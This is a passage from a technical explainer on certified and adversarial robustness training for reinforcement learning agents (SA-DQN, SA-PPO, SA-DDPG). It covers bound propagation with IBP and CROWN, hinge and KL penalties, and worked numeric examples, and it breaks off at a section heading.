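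How tightly an agent's actions can be bounded also depends on its training. When Zhang and colleagues bounded the actions of ordinary PPO agents, even CROWN often gave bounds too wide to be informative, but for SA-PPO agents they could use plain IBP.

### IBP+Backward and its cost

IBP needs about as much computation as two forward passes, one for the centres and one for the radii. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small digit classifier, an ordinary pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds and a pass with IBP took 3.5. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, so in this case computing guaranteed bounds was faster than searching for adversarial inputs. An earlier method based on linear relaxation took two minutes.

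Backward linear bounds are slow to compute because the lines for each hidden ReLU depend on its l and u, which must be found first. Ordinary CROWN finds them by running a separate backward calculation for each hidden layer in turn, treating that layer as the output. The 2019 paper estimates that this takes roughly Ln times as long as a forward pass for a network with L layers of n neurons, which is about 192 times as long for three layers of 64 neurons.

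IBP+Backward, which Zhang and colleagues first called CROWN-IBP, avoids most of this work. It takes l and u for the hidden neurons from IBP and runs a single backward calculation from the output. The worked example above used this method. With only one hidden layer, the bounds are as tight as CROWN's, because each coordinate of the observation can vary independently of the others, which makes IBP exact for the first set of sums. In deeper layers, IBP's intervals for the hidden neurons are wider than CROWN's, so the lines fit less closely.

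The backward calculation takes more time and memory as the number of outputs grows, but most agents have few outputs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a seven-layer classifier with ten classes took 1.9 times as long as normal with IBP and 4.7 times as long with IBP+Backward. A technique called loss fusion reduced the second figure to 2.8 by treating the training loss as the network's only output and bounding it, instead of bounding a separate difference for each class. It also reduced memory use from 4.6 times the normal amount to 2.3 times.

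For agents, the extra time depends on how much of the training time is spent on network updates. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one graphics card to train an ordinary DQN agent for an Atari game and about 50 hours for SA-DQN with IBP+Backward. Replacing the bounds with a gradient search saved only about 10 of the 50 hours. On many robot tasks, most of the time is spent simulating physics and the policy networks are small, so slower updates increase the total training time by a smaller proportion.

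### The auto_LiRPA library

SA-DQN and SA-PPO compute the bounds with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that Xu and colleagues wrote for PyTorch, a neural network framework. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". Earlier researchers had derived and programmed such bounds by hand for each type of network. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when every new network needed its own gradient code.

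The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. For each type of operation, a rule bounds the node's output by linear functions of its inputs. The backward calculation starts at the output and uses these rules to replace one node at a time by its inputs. If several later operations use the same node, the library first adds up their contributions, so it handles branching networks correctly. When only the original inputs are left, the result is a linear function of the observation, like 0.25x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.075 in the example.

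It then turns this function into a number. For a box of radius ε, no search through the corners is necessary:

upper limit = value at the true observation + ε × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

In the example, this gives −0.40 + 0.1 × (0.25 + 1.25) = −0.25, as before. Other kinds of perturbation need a different last step. For sentiment classifiers, Xu and colleagues bounded the effect of replacing up to six words with synonyms. Their method can also bound the effect of perturbing the network's weights.

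Zhang and colleagues give the library a function and a box, and it returns a differentiable upper bound on the function over that box. For SA-DQN, the function is the Q-value of another action minus the Q-value of the chosen action.

### Why looser bounds can train better

During training, SA-DQN and SA-PPO don't rely on the backward limit alone. They mix it with plain IBP:

training limit = β × backward limit + (1 − β) × IBP limit

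Both parts are guaranteed upper limits, so any mixture with β between 0 and 1 is one too. In the example, equal shares would give −0.20. β changes during training.

Experiments with classifiers had shown that the tightest bounds don't always produce the best networks, so adding a looser limit to a tighter one may help. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) named the problem, in which tighter relaxations led to worse certified robustness than IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) confirmed the pattern and tested a remedy in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. Their results include certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change.

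| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.55 | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| IBP+Backward | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.88% |

With ordinary training, IBP performed best despite having the lowest tightness score. Tighter methods didn't always do worse, though, since CROWN outperformed the looser IBP+Backward.

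The usual explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimize. CROWN's lower line has slope 1 or 0 depending on whether u or the absolute value of l is larger, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the limit jump. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with a single-neuron network, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower limit on the output is w if w is positive, and 1 if it is not. When gradient descent minimizes this limit from a positive w, it moves w towards 0. If a step takes w past 0, the limit jumps to 1 and the gradient becomes zero, so gradient descent cannot move w back. The IBP limit has no such jump. When Balauca and colleagues moved the weights of a small convolutional network along a line, the losses based on CROWN and IBP+Backward also jumped, while the IBP loss changed smoothly.

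CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter than IBP's, but the single neuron shows an exception. At w = 0.5, the true minimum of the output is 1, and IBP finds it exactly. CROWN gives 0.5 because its lower line drops below 0, which a ReLU's output never does. This may help explain a surprising result in a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who trained digit classifiers with IBP at ε = 0.3 and then tried to verify them with both methods. The verified error was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN.

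Another possible cause is that some bounds restrict a network too much, though researchers disagree about which ones do. In the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an older linear relaxation and a rising ε, and saw the weights of one layer stop growing and eventually shrink. They conjectured that such relaxations over-regularize the network at large radii, leaving it too little capacity. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Balauca and colleagues argue instead that IBP's loose bounds force such strong regularization that accuracy on unaltered images suffers.

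The remedy in the last column of the table directly tests the optimization explanation. Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, and proved that this average has no jumps. Tighter bounds then gave better networks, reversing the earlier order of results. This is good evidence that the jumps were a large part of the problem, although CROWN with smoothing beat IBP without smoothing by only 0.65 percentage points. The result also depends on the amount of noise. In their convolutional network, a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, while 0.000001 was too small to do so and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

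At the start of training, IBP produces very wide intervals, and Zhang and colleagues report that training with IBP alone often diverged. Some published IBP results were also hard to reproduce. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but they later told Zhang and colleagues that this required an additional adversarial-training loss. Without that loss, the error was 73.52%.

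Mixing the two bounds can combine the stable start of the backward bounds with the smoother loss of IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues started with the backward bounds and ended with IBP alone, and the best verified error fell from 70.81% with IBP throughout to 66.94%. At ε = 2/255, they kept the backward bounds to the end, and the error fell from 55.19% to 46.03%. The best choice seems to depend on the radius, with backward bounds more useful when the box is small.

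All these comparisons come from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used IBP+Backward for their agents in every environment, citing reports that IBP is unstable, and did not publish a comparison with other bounds. An agent's training data and targets change as it learns. These changes could make an unstable loss more harmful than it is for a classifier, or they could affect training more than the choice of bound does.

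## How does SA-DQN penalize a change in the chosen action?

For a DQN agent, the total variation distance is 0 if an altered observation leaves the top action unchanged and 1 if the top action changes, so gradient descent can't reduce the distance gradually. Suppose that at some observation in B(s), the wrong action's Q-value is 0.30 higher than the original top action's. An update that cuts this lead to 0.29 is progress, but the distance is still 1 and its slope is 0. SA-DQN therefore penalizes the size of the lead.

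### The hinge loss

Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation s. The worst gap at s is

G(s) = max [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ]

where the maximum runs over all observations ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*. If G(s) is negative, a* stays on top whatever the adversary shows, so the total variation is 0 throughout B(s). If G(s) is positive, at least one allowed observation changes the action. Unlike the total variation, G(s) also measures how close the network is to the other outcome, and it has a slope.

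The penalty that Zhang and colleagues define is

penalty = Σ max{ G(s), −c }

where the sum runs over the states in a training batch and c is a positive constant. This is a hinge loss: its graph is flat up to G = −c and then rises in a straight line.

Both Q-values in G(s) are computed from the same altered observation. A perturbation that raises all Q-values equally therefore adds no penalty, as it should, because it doesn't change the action. In the two-input network from the previous section, moving the observation from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.6) raises Q-left from 1.2 to 1.4 and Q-right from 0.75 to 0.85, so left's lead grows from 0.45 to 0.55.

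Because the penalty takes a maximum over actions, only the strongest alternative to the chosen action contributes to it in each state. In a game with 18 actions, the other 16 add nothing until one of them becomes the strongest.

The hinge loss is also a stand-in for the total variation in a precise sense. For any state,

largest total variation in B(s) ≤ 1 + max{ G(s), −c } / c

The right-hand side is above 1 when G(s) is positive and at least 0 when G(s) is negative. Its average over a batch is therefore an upper bound on the fraction of states in the batch where an attack can change the action. Theorem 5 uses the maximum over all states, which this average does not bound, but the version by Andam and colleagues needs only an average over visited states. The right-hand side can be well above the true value. With c = 0.2 and G(s) = −0.15, it is 0.25, but the true value is 0 because no attack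 on that state can change the action.

The floor at −c stops the network from lowering the penalty indefinitely by spreading its Q-values further apart after every chosen action is already safe from change. With a floor at 0, the penalty would have no further effect once a* tied with its rival at the worst observation, and the next update could undo that. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced a related loss for Q-networks, reports that training with no margin did not reach the desired robustness.

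### One training update

Algorithm 7 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues adds the penalty to an ordinary DQN update:

1. Take an action a in the game, usually the one with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one, and store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of N = 32 stored transitions.
3. For each s in the batch, find a*, the action that the current network prefers.
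4. Compute the target with the frozen copy of the network: y = r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′), or y = r if the episode ended there.
5. Compute the temporal-difference loss from the error y − Q(s, a).
6. For each s and each action other than a*, compute a guaranteed upper limit u on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over B(s).
7. Take the largest u for each s, and replace it with −c if it is lower than that.
8. Change the weights by one gradient step on

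(1/N) × [ Σ temporal-difference loss + κ × Σ max{ largest u, −c } ]

SA-DQN updates the frozen copy with the current weights every 2,000 steps. For the game RoadRunner, the researchers lengthened the interval to 32,000 steps because SA-DQN converged better that way.

The loss in step 5 is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and the absolute error minus 0.5 for larger errors. An error of 0.485 contributes 0.118. An error of 10 contributes 9.5 instead of 50, which is half its square, so a single bad prediction can't dominate the batch.

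The temporal-difference loss must use a, because the reward r followed from that action. The buffer holds 200,000 transitions, so a may have been chosen by a much older network or at random. The penalty instead uses a*, which step 3 recomputes each time, so a* for the same frame can change during training.

The released code clips the box to the valid pixel range, so a black pixel can only become brighter and a white one only darker. It also uses prioritized replay, which draws transitions with a large temporal-difference error more often. The priority does not include the penalty, so frames on which the agent is easy to attack are not drawn more often for that reason. The paper describes the agents as Double DQN, a variant in which the current network picks the next action and the frozen copy scores it, but both Algorithm 7 and the released code use the plain maximum in step 4.

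The two-input network shows how the penalty works at a single state. The agent goes left, so a* is left and the only other action is right. With an illustrative c = 0.2, IBP gives u = −0.15, which proves that the action can't change. The penalty still has a gradient, because −0.15 is above the floor of −0.2. The backward bound is −0.25, which is below the floor, so the penalty becomes a constant −0.2 and has no gradient.

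The true worst gap is −0.25, so training with the IBP bound keeps changing the weights for a state that already has the required margin. Suppose only the weight of h₁ in Q-right could change. Training would lower that weight from 2 to about 1.83 before u reached −0.2. The true worst gap would then be −0.30, a margin 1.5 times c. Q-right at the true observation would also fall from 0.75 to 0.73, which is an error if 0.75 was correct.

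SA-DQN mixes the two bounds, so u in this state is −0.15 − 0.10β, where β is the weight on the backward bound. The penalty is active only while β is below 0.5. Because β falls during training, the penalty can become active again in a state even if the network has not changed.

### Searching for the worst case instead

Algorithm 7 also has a version without bounds. It replaces step 6 with a PGD search for the observation that gives the strongest rival the largest lead, and puts the gap at that observation into the hinge loss. The two versions err in opposite directions:

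gap found by PGD ≤ G(s) ≤ largest u

In the example so far, a single PGD step finds the worst corner. It fails when the true observation is (0.5, 0.55). There x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₁ is 0 and small changes to the observation leave it at 0. The gradient therefore depends only on h₂, and the step lowers both inputs, ending at (0.4, 0.45). The worst observation is (0.6, 0.45), where h₁ is positive.

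| How the gap is estimated at (0.5, 0.55) | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| PGD | −0.425 |
| True worst case | −0.375 |
| Backward linear bounds | −0.350 |
| IBP | −0.275 |

With a floor at −0.4, the PGD version would not penalize this state, even though its true margin is too small. Both bounds would keep the penalty active. More search steps wouldn't help, because the slope points the same way all along the path, but a random starting point might.

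An underestimate can let the gap grow unnoticed at observations that the search misses. An overestimate leaves the network less free to fit its Q-values, because training also rules out attacks that don't exist, as with the weight that fell to 1.83. Zhang and colleagues offer both versions, but the bounds couldn't certify any of their PGD-trained agents' actions.

The released code for the PGD version also departs from Algorithm 7. It adds up the gaps of all the states in the batch and applies the floor to the total, whereas Algorithm 7 applies it to each state. Suppose a batch has 31 states with a gap of −0.1 and one with a gap of +0.5, where the attack succeeds. The total is −2.6, which is below the floor when c = 1, so the vulnerable state produces no gradient. Under Algorithm 7, all 32 states would be above the floor and the penalty would act on each of them. When the total is above the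 floor, the penalty is also weighted 32 times as heavily as it would be with an average and the same κ. Differences in score between the two versions may therefore come partly from this code and not only from the choice between searching and bounding.

### The network supplies its own labels

Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty resembles robust training for a classifier, with a* as the "correct" label. But a* is only the action the network currently rates highest, so the penalty makes that choice harder to change whether it is right or wrong.

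A rough calculation shows how the penalty can preserve a mistake. Suppose the true values in some state are 1.2 for left and 1.3 for right, but the network currently gives left the higher Q-value. Suppose also that the two Q-values can change independently, that there is no perturbation, and that κ is 0.01, one of the values the researchers tried. The temporal-difference loss pulls each Q-value towards its true value with a force equal to the error times the action's share of the samples. The penalty pushes left up and right down with a constant force of 0.01. If right makes up 5% of the samples from this state, its Q-value settles where 0.05 × error = 0.01. The error is then 0.2, so right settles at 1.10, while left settles at about 1.21. The agent keeps going left, although ordinary DQN would have corrected the mistake.

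If right makes up 20% of the samples, its value can rise towards 1.25, while left's can reach only 1.21. Right therefore overtakes left, a* changes, and the penalty then favors right. In this example, the switch happens if right's share is above about 11%. A mistake that loses more value is easier to correct. If right were worth 2.0, a share of little more than 1% would be enough.

The penalty mainly entrenches small mistakes about actions that the agent rarely tries. Late in training, a DQN agent makes few random moves, so it rarely tries most actions. This risk is greatest at the start, when the network's preferences are close to arbitrary, and Zhang and colleagues leave the penalty out for the first quarter of training.

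Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate student network for robustness. Its labels come from the DQN, so a wrong label is an ordinary DQN mistake that standard training can still correct. SA-DQN uses one network for both tasks, which makes training simpler but lets the penalty influence the labels.

### A contest over the scale of the Q-values

Q-values predict return, so the difference between two of them has a correct size, and the hinge loss can push it away from that size. Classifiers do not have this problem because their outputs have no natural scale. Doubling the difference between two class scores makes a classifier more confident, but there is no measured quantity that the difference should match.

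The correct difference between Q-values is often tiny, because a Q-value assumes that the agent acts well after the current move. At γ = 0.99, if a wrong move only delays a point by one step, the correct difference is 0.01. If it delays the point by ten steps, the difference is about 0.10. Both are below c = 0.2, so the penalty would be active even if no perturbation were possible.

The paper calls c "a small positive constant" and gives no value. The released code sets it to 1 unless a configuration file specifies another number. That is not small for these agents, because the researchers clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1 between two actions' values equals the largest reward an agent can receive in one step.

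*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* criticizes SA-DQN's constant margin because it has undesirable effects when the natural gap between Q-values is smaller than the margin. The network then has to widen the gap by raising the higher Q-value and lowering the other. Over an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN's predictions were consistently higher than the discounted rewards that followed. The paper's own loss instead scales the margin with the gap between the Q-values.

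A rough calculation suggests how a small κ can noticeably bias the Q-values. If the agent nearly always takes a*, the Q-value of a* settles about κ above its target wherever the penalty is active. The target includes the next state's Q-value, which is also too high, so the excess accumulates like a reward of κ per step. If the penalty is active in every state, the total excess is κ/(1−γ), which is 1 when κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

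The agent only compares actions, so an excess that is the same everywhere wouldn't change its behaviour. An uneven excess could draw the agent towards the states where its actions are hardest to protect, because states in which the penalty stays active look slightly better than they are. With κ = 0.01, this false reward is at most about 0.01 points per step, so it would affect only close choices.

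The penalty applies the same margin in every state, and many of the states that fall short of it are ones where the choice of action hardly matters. If the correct gap between two actions' Q-values is 0.01, an attacker who switches the action lowers the agent's expected return by only 0.01, provided the agent acts well afterwards. Under a sustained attack the agent may not be able to act well afterwards, and many small losses can then add up to a lost game.

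The hinge is not the only possible loss. Zhang and colleagues mention cross-entropy as an alternative, and their code in fact uses it for the version with bounds unless the configuration file turns the hinge on. For each state, the cross-entropy penalty is

ln( 1 + Σ exp(u) )

where the sum runs over all the rivals of a*. It has no floor. In the two-input example it is 0.62 for the IBP limit of −0.15 and 0.58 for the backward limit of −0.25, and its slope with respect to u is 0.46 and 0.44. Every rival contributes, and the pressure to widen the gap fades gradually as u falls but never stops. At u = −1, where a hinge with c = 1 switches off, the slope is still 0.27. Cross-entropy therefore removes the choice of c without removing the contest with the temporal-difference loss.

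### Certifying an action

The limits that SA-DQN computes in step 6 can also be used to prove that no observation in B(s) changes a trained agent's action at s. Such a proof is called an action certificate. Zhang and colleagues count a* as certified if u is at most 0 for every other action. The action certification rate is the share of an agent's steps that pass this test.

The threshold for a certificate is 0, but the training penalty stays active until the IBP limit falls to −c. In the two-input example, the limit of −0.15 is low enough for a certificate, but the penalty still applies because −0.15 is above −c. The extra margin is useful because the agent will meet states that were not in its training batches, where the gap may be somewhat smaller.

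An action may fail the test only because the bound u is too loose. A tighter bound can sometimes certify the same action without changing the network.

In a laboratory test, the researchers know the true observation s and can centre the box on it. A deployed agent receives only ŝ, which may already be altered, but it can still check its action by centring the box on ŝ. If ŝ lies within ε of s in every coordinate, then s lies in this new box. A certificate for the new box therefore proves that the agent would have taken the same action without the attack. The check needs one bound calculation per decision, and its guarantee holds only if the attacker stayed within ε.

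An episode in which every action has a certificate earns the same total reward under any allowed attack. Extending this guarantee to episodes with uncertified steps takes much more computation because each possible action at such a step leads to a different continuation, and Zhang and colleagues note that all of them would need checking. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps give 2²⁰ episodes, about a million. Even when every step is certified, the guarantee covers only that episode's starting conditions. The games start randomly, so each new episode needs its own certificates.

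## How does SA-PPO limit the shift in a random policy's action distribution?

SA-DQN's hinge loss compares the chosen action with each alternative. A robot's joint torque can take any value in a range, so the alternatives can't be listed. During training, a PPO agent also samples each action from a Gaussian distribution, and an altered observation changes the probabilities of all actions. SA-PPO therefore penalizes the KL divergence between the action distribution at the true observation and the action distribution at the worst altered observation.

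### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

A Gaussian distribution over the torques of k joints has a mean μ, which holds one central torque per joint, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the random spread around it. The KL divergence of two such distributions is

KL = ½ × [ trace(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) − k + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) + ln( det Σ₂ / det Σ₁ ) ]

In the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, the network computes the mean from the observation, but Σ is the same for every observation. An attack can then move the mean but not the spread. With Σ₁ = Σ₂ = Σ, the trace equals k and cancels the −k, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. What remains is

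KL = ½ × (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

If the noise is independent across joints, the KL divergence is half the sum, over all joints, of (shift in mean / standard deviation)². A shift of 0.1 in one joint's mean torque gives a KL divergence of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.02 if it is 0.5. Swapping s and ŝ doesn't change the result, unlike in the two-action example.

For Gaussians with a common Σ, total variation has a simple formula too. Let d be the overall shift in standard deviations, which equals √(2 × KL). The total variation distance is then

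TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both measures grow with d, so they agree on which observation in B(s) is the worst. KL divergence is still the better loss for training. At d = 6, the total variation is 0.997 and its slope is only 0.004, so gradient descent would hardly move, much as it would for a DQN agent whose total variation is stuck at 1. The KL divergence at the same point is 18 and its slope is 6.

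### From bounds on the means to a bound on the KL divergence

Bound propagation gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the mean of each joint over the whole of B(s). The mean at ŝ can't be further from the mean at s than the more distant of the two limits. The KL divergence is therefore at most

½ × sum over joints of max{ (u − μ(s))², (l − μ(s))² } / σ²

where σ is that joint's standard deviation.

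Suppose a robot has two joints, with means of 0.2 and −0.1 at the true observation. Bound propagation shows that the first mean stays in [0.1, 0.4] and the second in [−0.3, 0.0]. The larger deviation is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the first joint, and −0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.2 for the second. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for both joints, the limit is

½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) / 0.5² = 0.16

and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most √0.08, or about 0.28. The same bounds on the means give quite different results for other standard deviations:

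| Standard deviation | Limit on KL | Limit on total variation by Pinsker's inequality | Limit on total variation by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.125 | 2.56 | 1.13 (uninformative) | 0.74 |

For small shifts, Pinsker's inequality overstates the total variation of these Gaussians by about 25%, so that step adds little slack. The bounds on the means may add more, because the formula assumes that every joint's mean can reach its worst limit at the same observation. Suppose the first mean reaches 0.4 only at an observation where the second is 0.0, and the second reaches −0.3 only where the first is 0.1. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the true worst-case KL divergence is then ½ × (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.25 = 0.10, not the 0.16 that the formula gives. SA-DQN removed some similar slack by subtracting the output weights before computing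 the bounds. The same subtraction doesn't work here, because the KL divergence squares each shift before adding them up.

The shift in the action distribution also grows with the number of joints, which is three for Hopper and 17 for Humanoid. If an attack moves every mean by 0.2 standard deviations, each joint contributes a KL divergence of 0.02, so Humanoid's total is 0.34. The total variation distance is 0.08 for one joint and 0.32 for all 17. A perturbation that barely affects any single joint can therefore change the robot's overall action distribution substantially.

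### What the penalty does to the policy

A linear policy for one joint shows what kind of network the penalty favours. Suppose the mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and let W be the sum of the absolute weights. The largest shift that an attack can cause is then εW, and the penalty is

½ × (εW/σ)²

At Hopper's radius of 0.075, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and W = 2, the mean can shift by up to 0.15 and the penalty is 0.18. Halving all the weights reduces the penalty to 0.045, but it also halves the robot's response to everything it senses, including a real loss of balance.

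The hinge loss in SA-DQN has a constant slope until it reaches its floor, where the slope becomes zero. The KL penalty has no such cutoff, but its slope shrinks in proportion to W, so weak responses are barely penalized. At W = 0.2, the penalty is 0.0018.

The KL penalty also doesn't entrench a mistaken choice, as the hinge loss can. Adding the same constant to the mean torque at every observation leaves the penalty unchanged, so it doesn't favor any particular torque. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the agent will probably respond too weakly to changes in its observations or, in the extreme, produce the same action distribution for all of them.

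### Could an agent lower the penalty by acting more randomly?

Raising the standard deviation also reduces the penalty, because the same shift in the means is then smaller relative to the noise. In the table, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the KL limit from 0.64 to 0.16 without any change to the network that computes the means.

This is a real gain by the standard of Theorem 5. The coin-flipping policy in the three-state example is the extreme case, but it lost half the undisturbed return. Random torques also lose a walking robot some reward, and the ordinary PPO loss accounts for that. Whether training adds noise would therefore depend on κ and on how much noise the task tolerates.

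The penalty's effect also depends on which parameters it can change. Zhang and colleagues write the Gaussian penalty as a function of the mean network's parameters alone, which holds Σ fixed. But their pseudocode for SA-PPO, Algorithm 5, minimizes the whole objective over all the policy's parameters, which in PPO normally include the standard deviations. In that case, increasing the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.26 would lower the KL limit from 0.64 to 0.59, so the penalty's gradient would push the standard deviation up. An implementation can prevent this by treating Σ as a constant when computing that gradient.

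A side effect of blocking the gradient is that a fixed κ penalizes the same shift more heavily as the policy becomes less random, which usually happens as PPO agents improve. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the bounds on the means stay the same, the KL limit rises from 0.16 to 4, so the shift gets 25 times as much weight late in training as at the start.

In any case, an agent that had lowered its penalty only by adding noise would lose that protection in later tests. In the instructions for the code released with their follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues call it important to disable random actions during evaluation. The test commands for SA-PPO agents do so, and each agent then applies its mean torques.

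Theorem 5 also stops being useful when the noise is switched off. Without noise, the policy puts all its probability on a single action, so any shift in the mean gives a total variation of 1. The limit on the mean still holds. In the two-joint example, the vector of mean torques moves by at most √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, for every standard deviation in the table. A small change in the torques should do little harm to a robot whose motion changes smoothly with them, but Theorem 5 doesn't prove that.

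### Why an ordinary gradient search cannot start

SA-PPO, like SA-DQN, has a version that searches for the worst observation instead of bounding it. Plain PGD fails at the first step. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the altered observation is

J(ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where J(ŝ) contains the slopes of the means with respect to each reading. At ŝ = s the last factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The reason is simple: the KL divergence of a distribution from itself is 0, its lowest possible value, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. A search that starts at the true observation and follows the gradient stays there and reports that no attack works.

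SA-DQN doesn't have this problem because its search compares the Q-values of two different actions, and the gap between those values usually has a nonzero gradient at the true observation.

Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

ŝ ← ŝ + η × gradient + √(2η/b) × noise

Here η is the step size, b controls the amount of noise, and the noise is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each reading. After each step, the search moves any reading that has left B(s) back to the edge of the box. The gradient is zero at s, so the first step consists only of noise, but it moves the search to a point where the gradient is no longer zero and can point towards larger shifts. The noise also helps the search leave poor local maxima. SGLD needs only first derivatives, although one NeurIPS reviewer described the optimization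 as computationally demanding and second-order.

A one-reading policy shows both the escape and its limits. Suppose the true reading x is 0, ε is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The mean is 3x when x is positive and x when it is negative, so the robot reacts three times as strongly to one side as to the other. Suppose the first draw of noise moves the search to x = 0.01. With η = 0.05, and leaving out later noise for simplicity, the next steps are:

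1. The gradient at 0.01 is 0.36, which moves the search to 0.028.
2. The gradient there is 1.01, which moves it to 0.078.
3. The gradient has risen to 2.82, and the next step would overshoot the box, so the search stops at the edge, x = 0.1.

The KL divergence at x = 0.1 is ½ × 0.3² / 0.5² = 0.18, which is the true worst case. But the first draw is just as likely to move the search to x = −0.01. From there the gradient leads left, and the largest KL divergence the search can find is 0.02, at x = −0.1, which is a ninth of the true worst case. Larger noise could carry the search back across 0, but it would also make the search less accurate afterwards.

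IBP avoids this difficulty for this policy. It bounds the mean between −0.1 and 0.3, which limits the KL divergence to exactly 0.18. In deeper networks, IBP's bound will usually be higher than the true maximum, while SGLD's estimate may be lower, as with the two versions of SA-DQN.

SGLD uses new noise at each training update, so a later search may find a direction that an earlier one missed. Over many updates, the penalty acts on both sides of the example. The search for the largest KL divergence can also be used to attack a trained agent, which Zhang and colleagues call the maximal action difference (MAD) attack.

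The SGLD update printed in the paper's appendix has a sign error that any implementation needs to correct. It subtracts the gradient, which is standard for finding a minimum but here would lead the search back towards s. The paper also calls the noise parameter an "inverse temperature" in one appendix and a "temperature" in another, which have opposite effects. With η = 0.01 and a parameter of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 under the first interpretation and 0.014 under the second. At Hopper's radius of 0.075, the first would push nearly every state coordinate to the edge of the box at each step, and the gradient would hardly matter.

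Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues also used SGLD to train robust agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, but they applied the noise to the weights of two learners in a game. SA-PPO applies noise only to the observation being searched and updates the policy's weights with ordinary gradient steps.

### One round of training

Algorithm 5 repeats the following steps:

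1. Run the current policy in the environment, without an attack, and collect a set of episodes.
2. For each step of each episode, add up the discounted rewards that followed.
3. Train a second network, the value network, to predict these sums from the observation.
4. Use its predictions to estimate the advantage of each action taken.
5. For each collected state, estimate the largest KL divergence over B(s), either with SGLD or with the bounds.
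6. Update the policy with the Adam optimizer, a common form of gradient descent, using the PPO objective and κ times the penalty.

Step 6 uses two policy comparisons that are easy to confuse. PPO's clipped ratio compares the new policy with the old one at the same observation, while the penalty compares the new policy at one observation with the same policy at a nearby observation. A policy could satisfy either constraint without satisfying the other. For example, it might hardly change from round to round but be highly sensitive to small perturbations in every round.

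The penalty applies only to the policy network. The value network's output may change sharply with small changes in the observation, but this can't affect a trained agent, which no longer uses the value network. During training, the value network receives only true observations, because attacked ones are used only in the penalty. Unlike in adversarial training, attacked observations therefore don't distort the advantages.

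In each round, SA-PPO also uses states that the current policy has just visited instead of drawing them from a replay buffer. This brings the penalty closer to the average in the corrected theorem.

The objective printed in Algorithm 5 contains an error. It instructs the reader to minimize

PPO objective + κ × penalty

But PPO maximizes its objective, as described earlier. Take an action with an advantage of 1. Making it 10% likelier raises the PPO objective from 1 to 1.1, and a program that minimized the printed formula would instead make this good action rarer. The loss should be

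− PPO objective + κ × penalty

so that the same change lowers it from −1 to −1.1. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained did learn to walk and run, which they could hardly have done with the printed sign, so the error is probably confined to the text.

### Policies without randomness

Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a policy network outputs a single action for each observation and a second network estimates that action's Q-value. Their variant, SA-DDPG, penalizes the largest distance ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ between the actions at the true and altered observations, which is at most 0.28 in the two-joint example. Because total variation is uninformative for deterministic policies, Theorem 6 adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the policy's actions. For a small distance d between the actions, it gives a total variation of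 about 0.80 × d/σ. This is twice the value under the standard definition, 0.40 × d/σ, because a lemma in the proof leaves out a factor of ½. The error doesn't affect training, because the choice of κ absorbs it. The penalty's use of an unsquared distance matters more in practice, because its slope stays constant as the shift becomes small, unlike that of the KL penalty. The policy objective in Algorithm 6 has a sign error similar to the one in Algorithm 5. In the notes to the SA-DDPG code, Zhang, Chen and colleagues offer both SGLD and IBP+Backward for estimating the worst case, and suggest applying the same penalty to TD3 and SAC, two newer algorithms that generally perform better than DDPG.

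### Is the penalty new?

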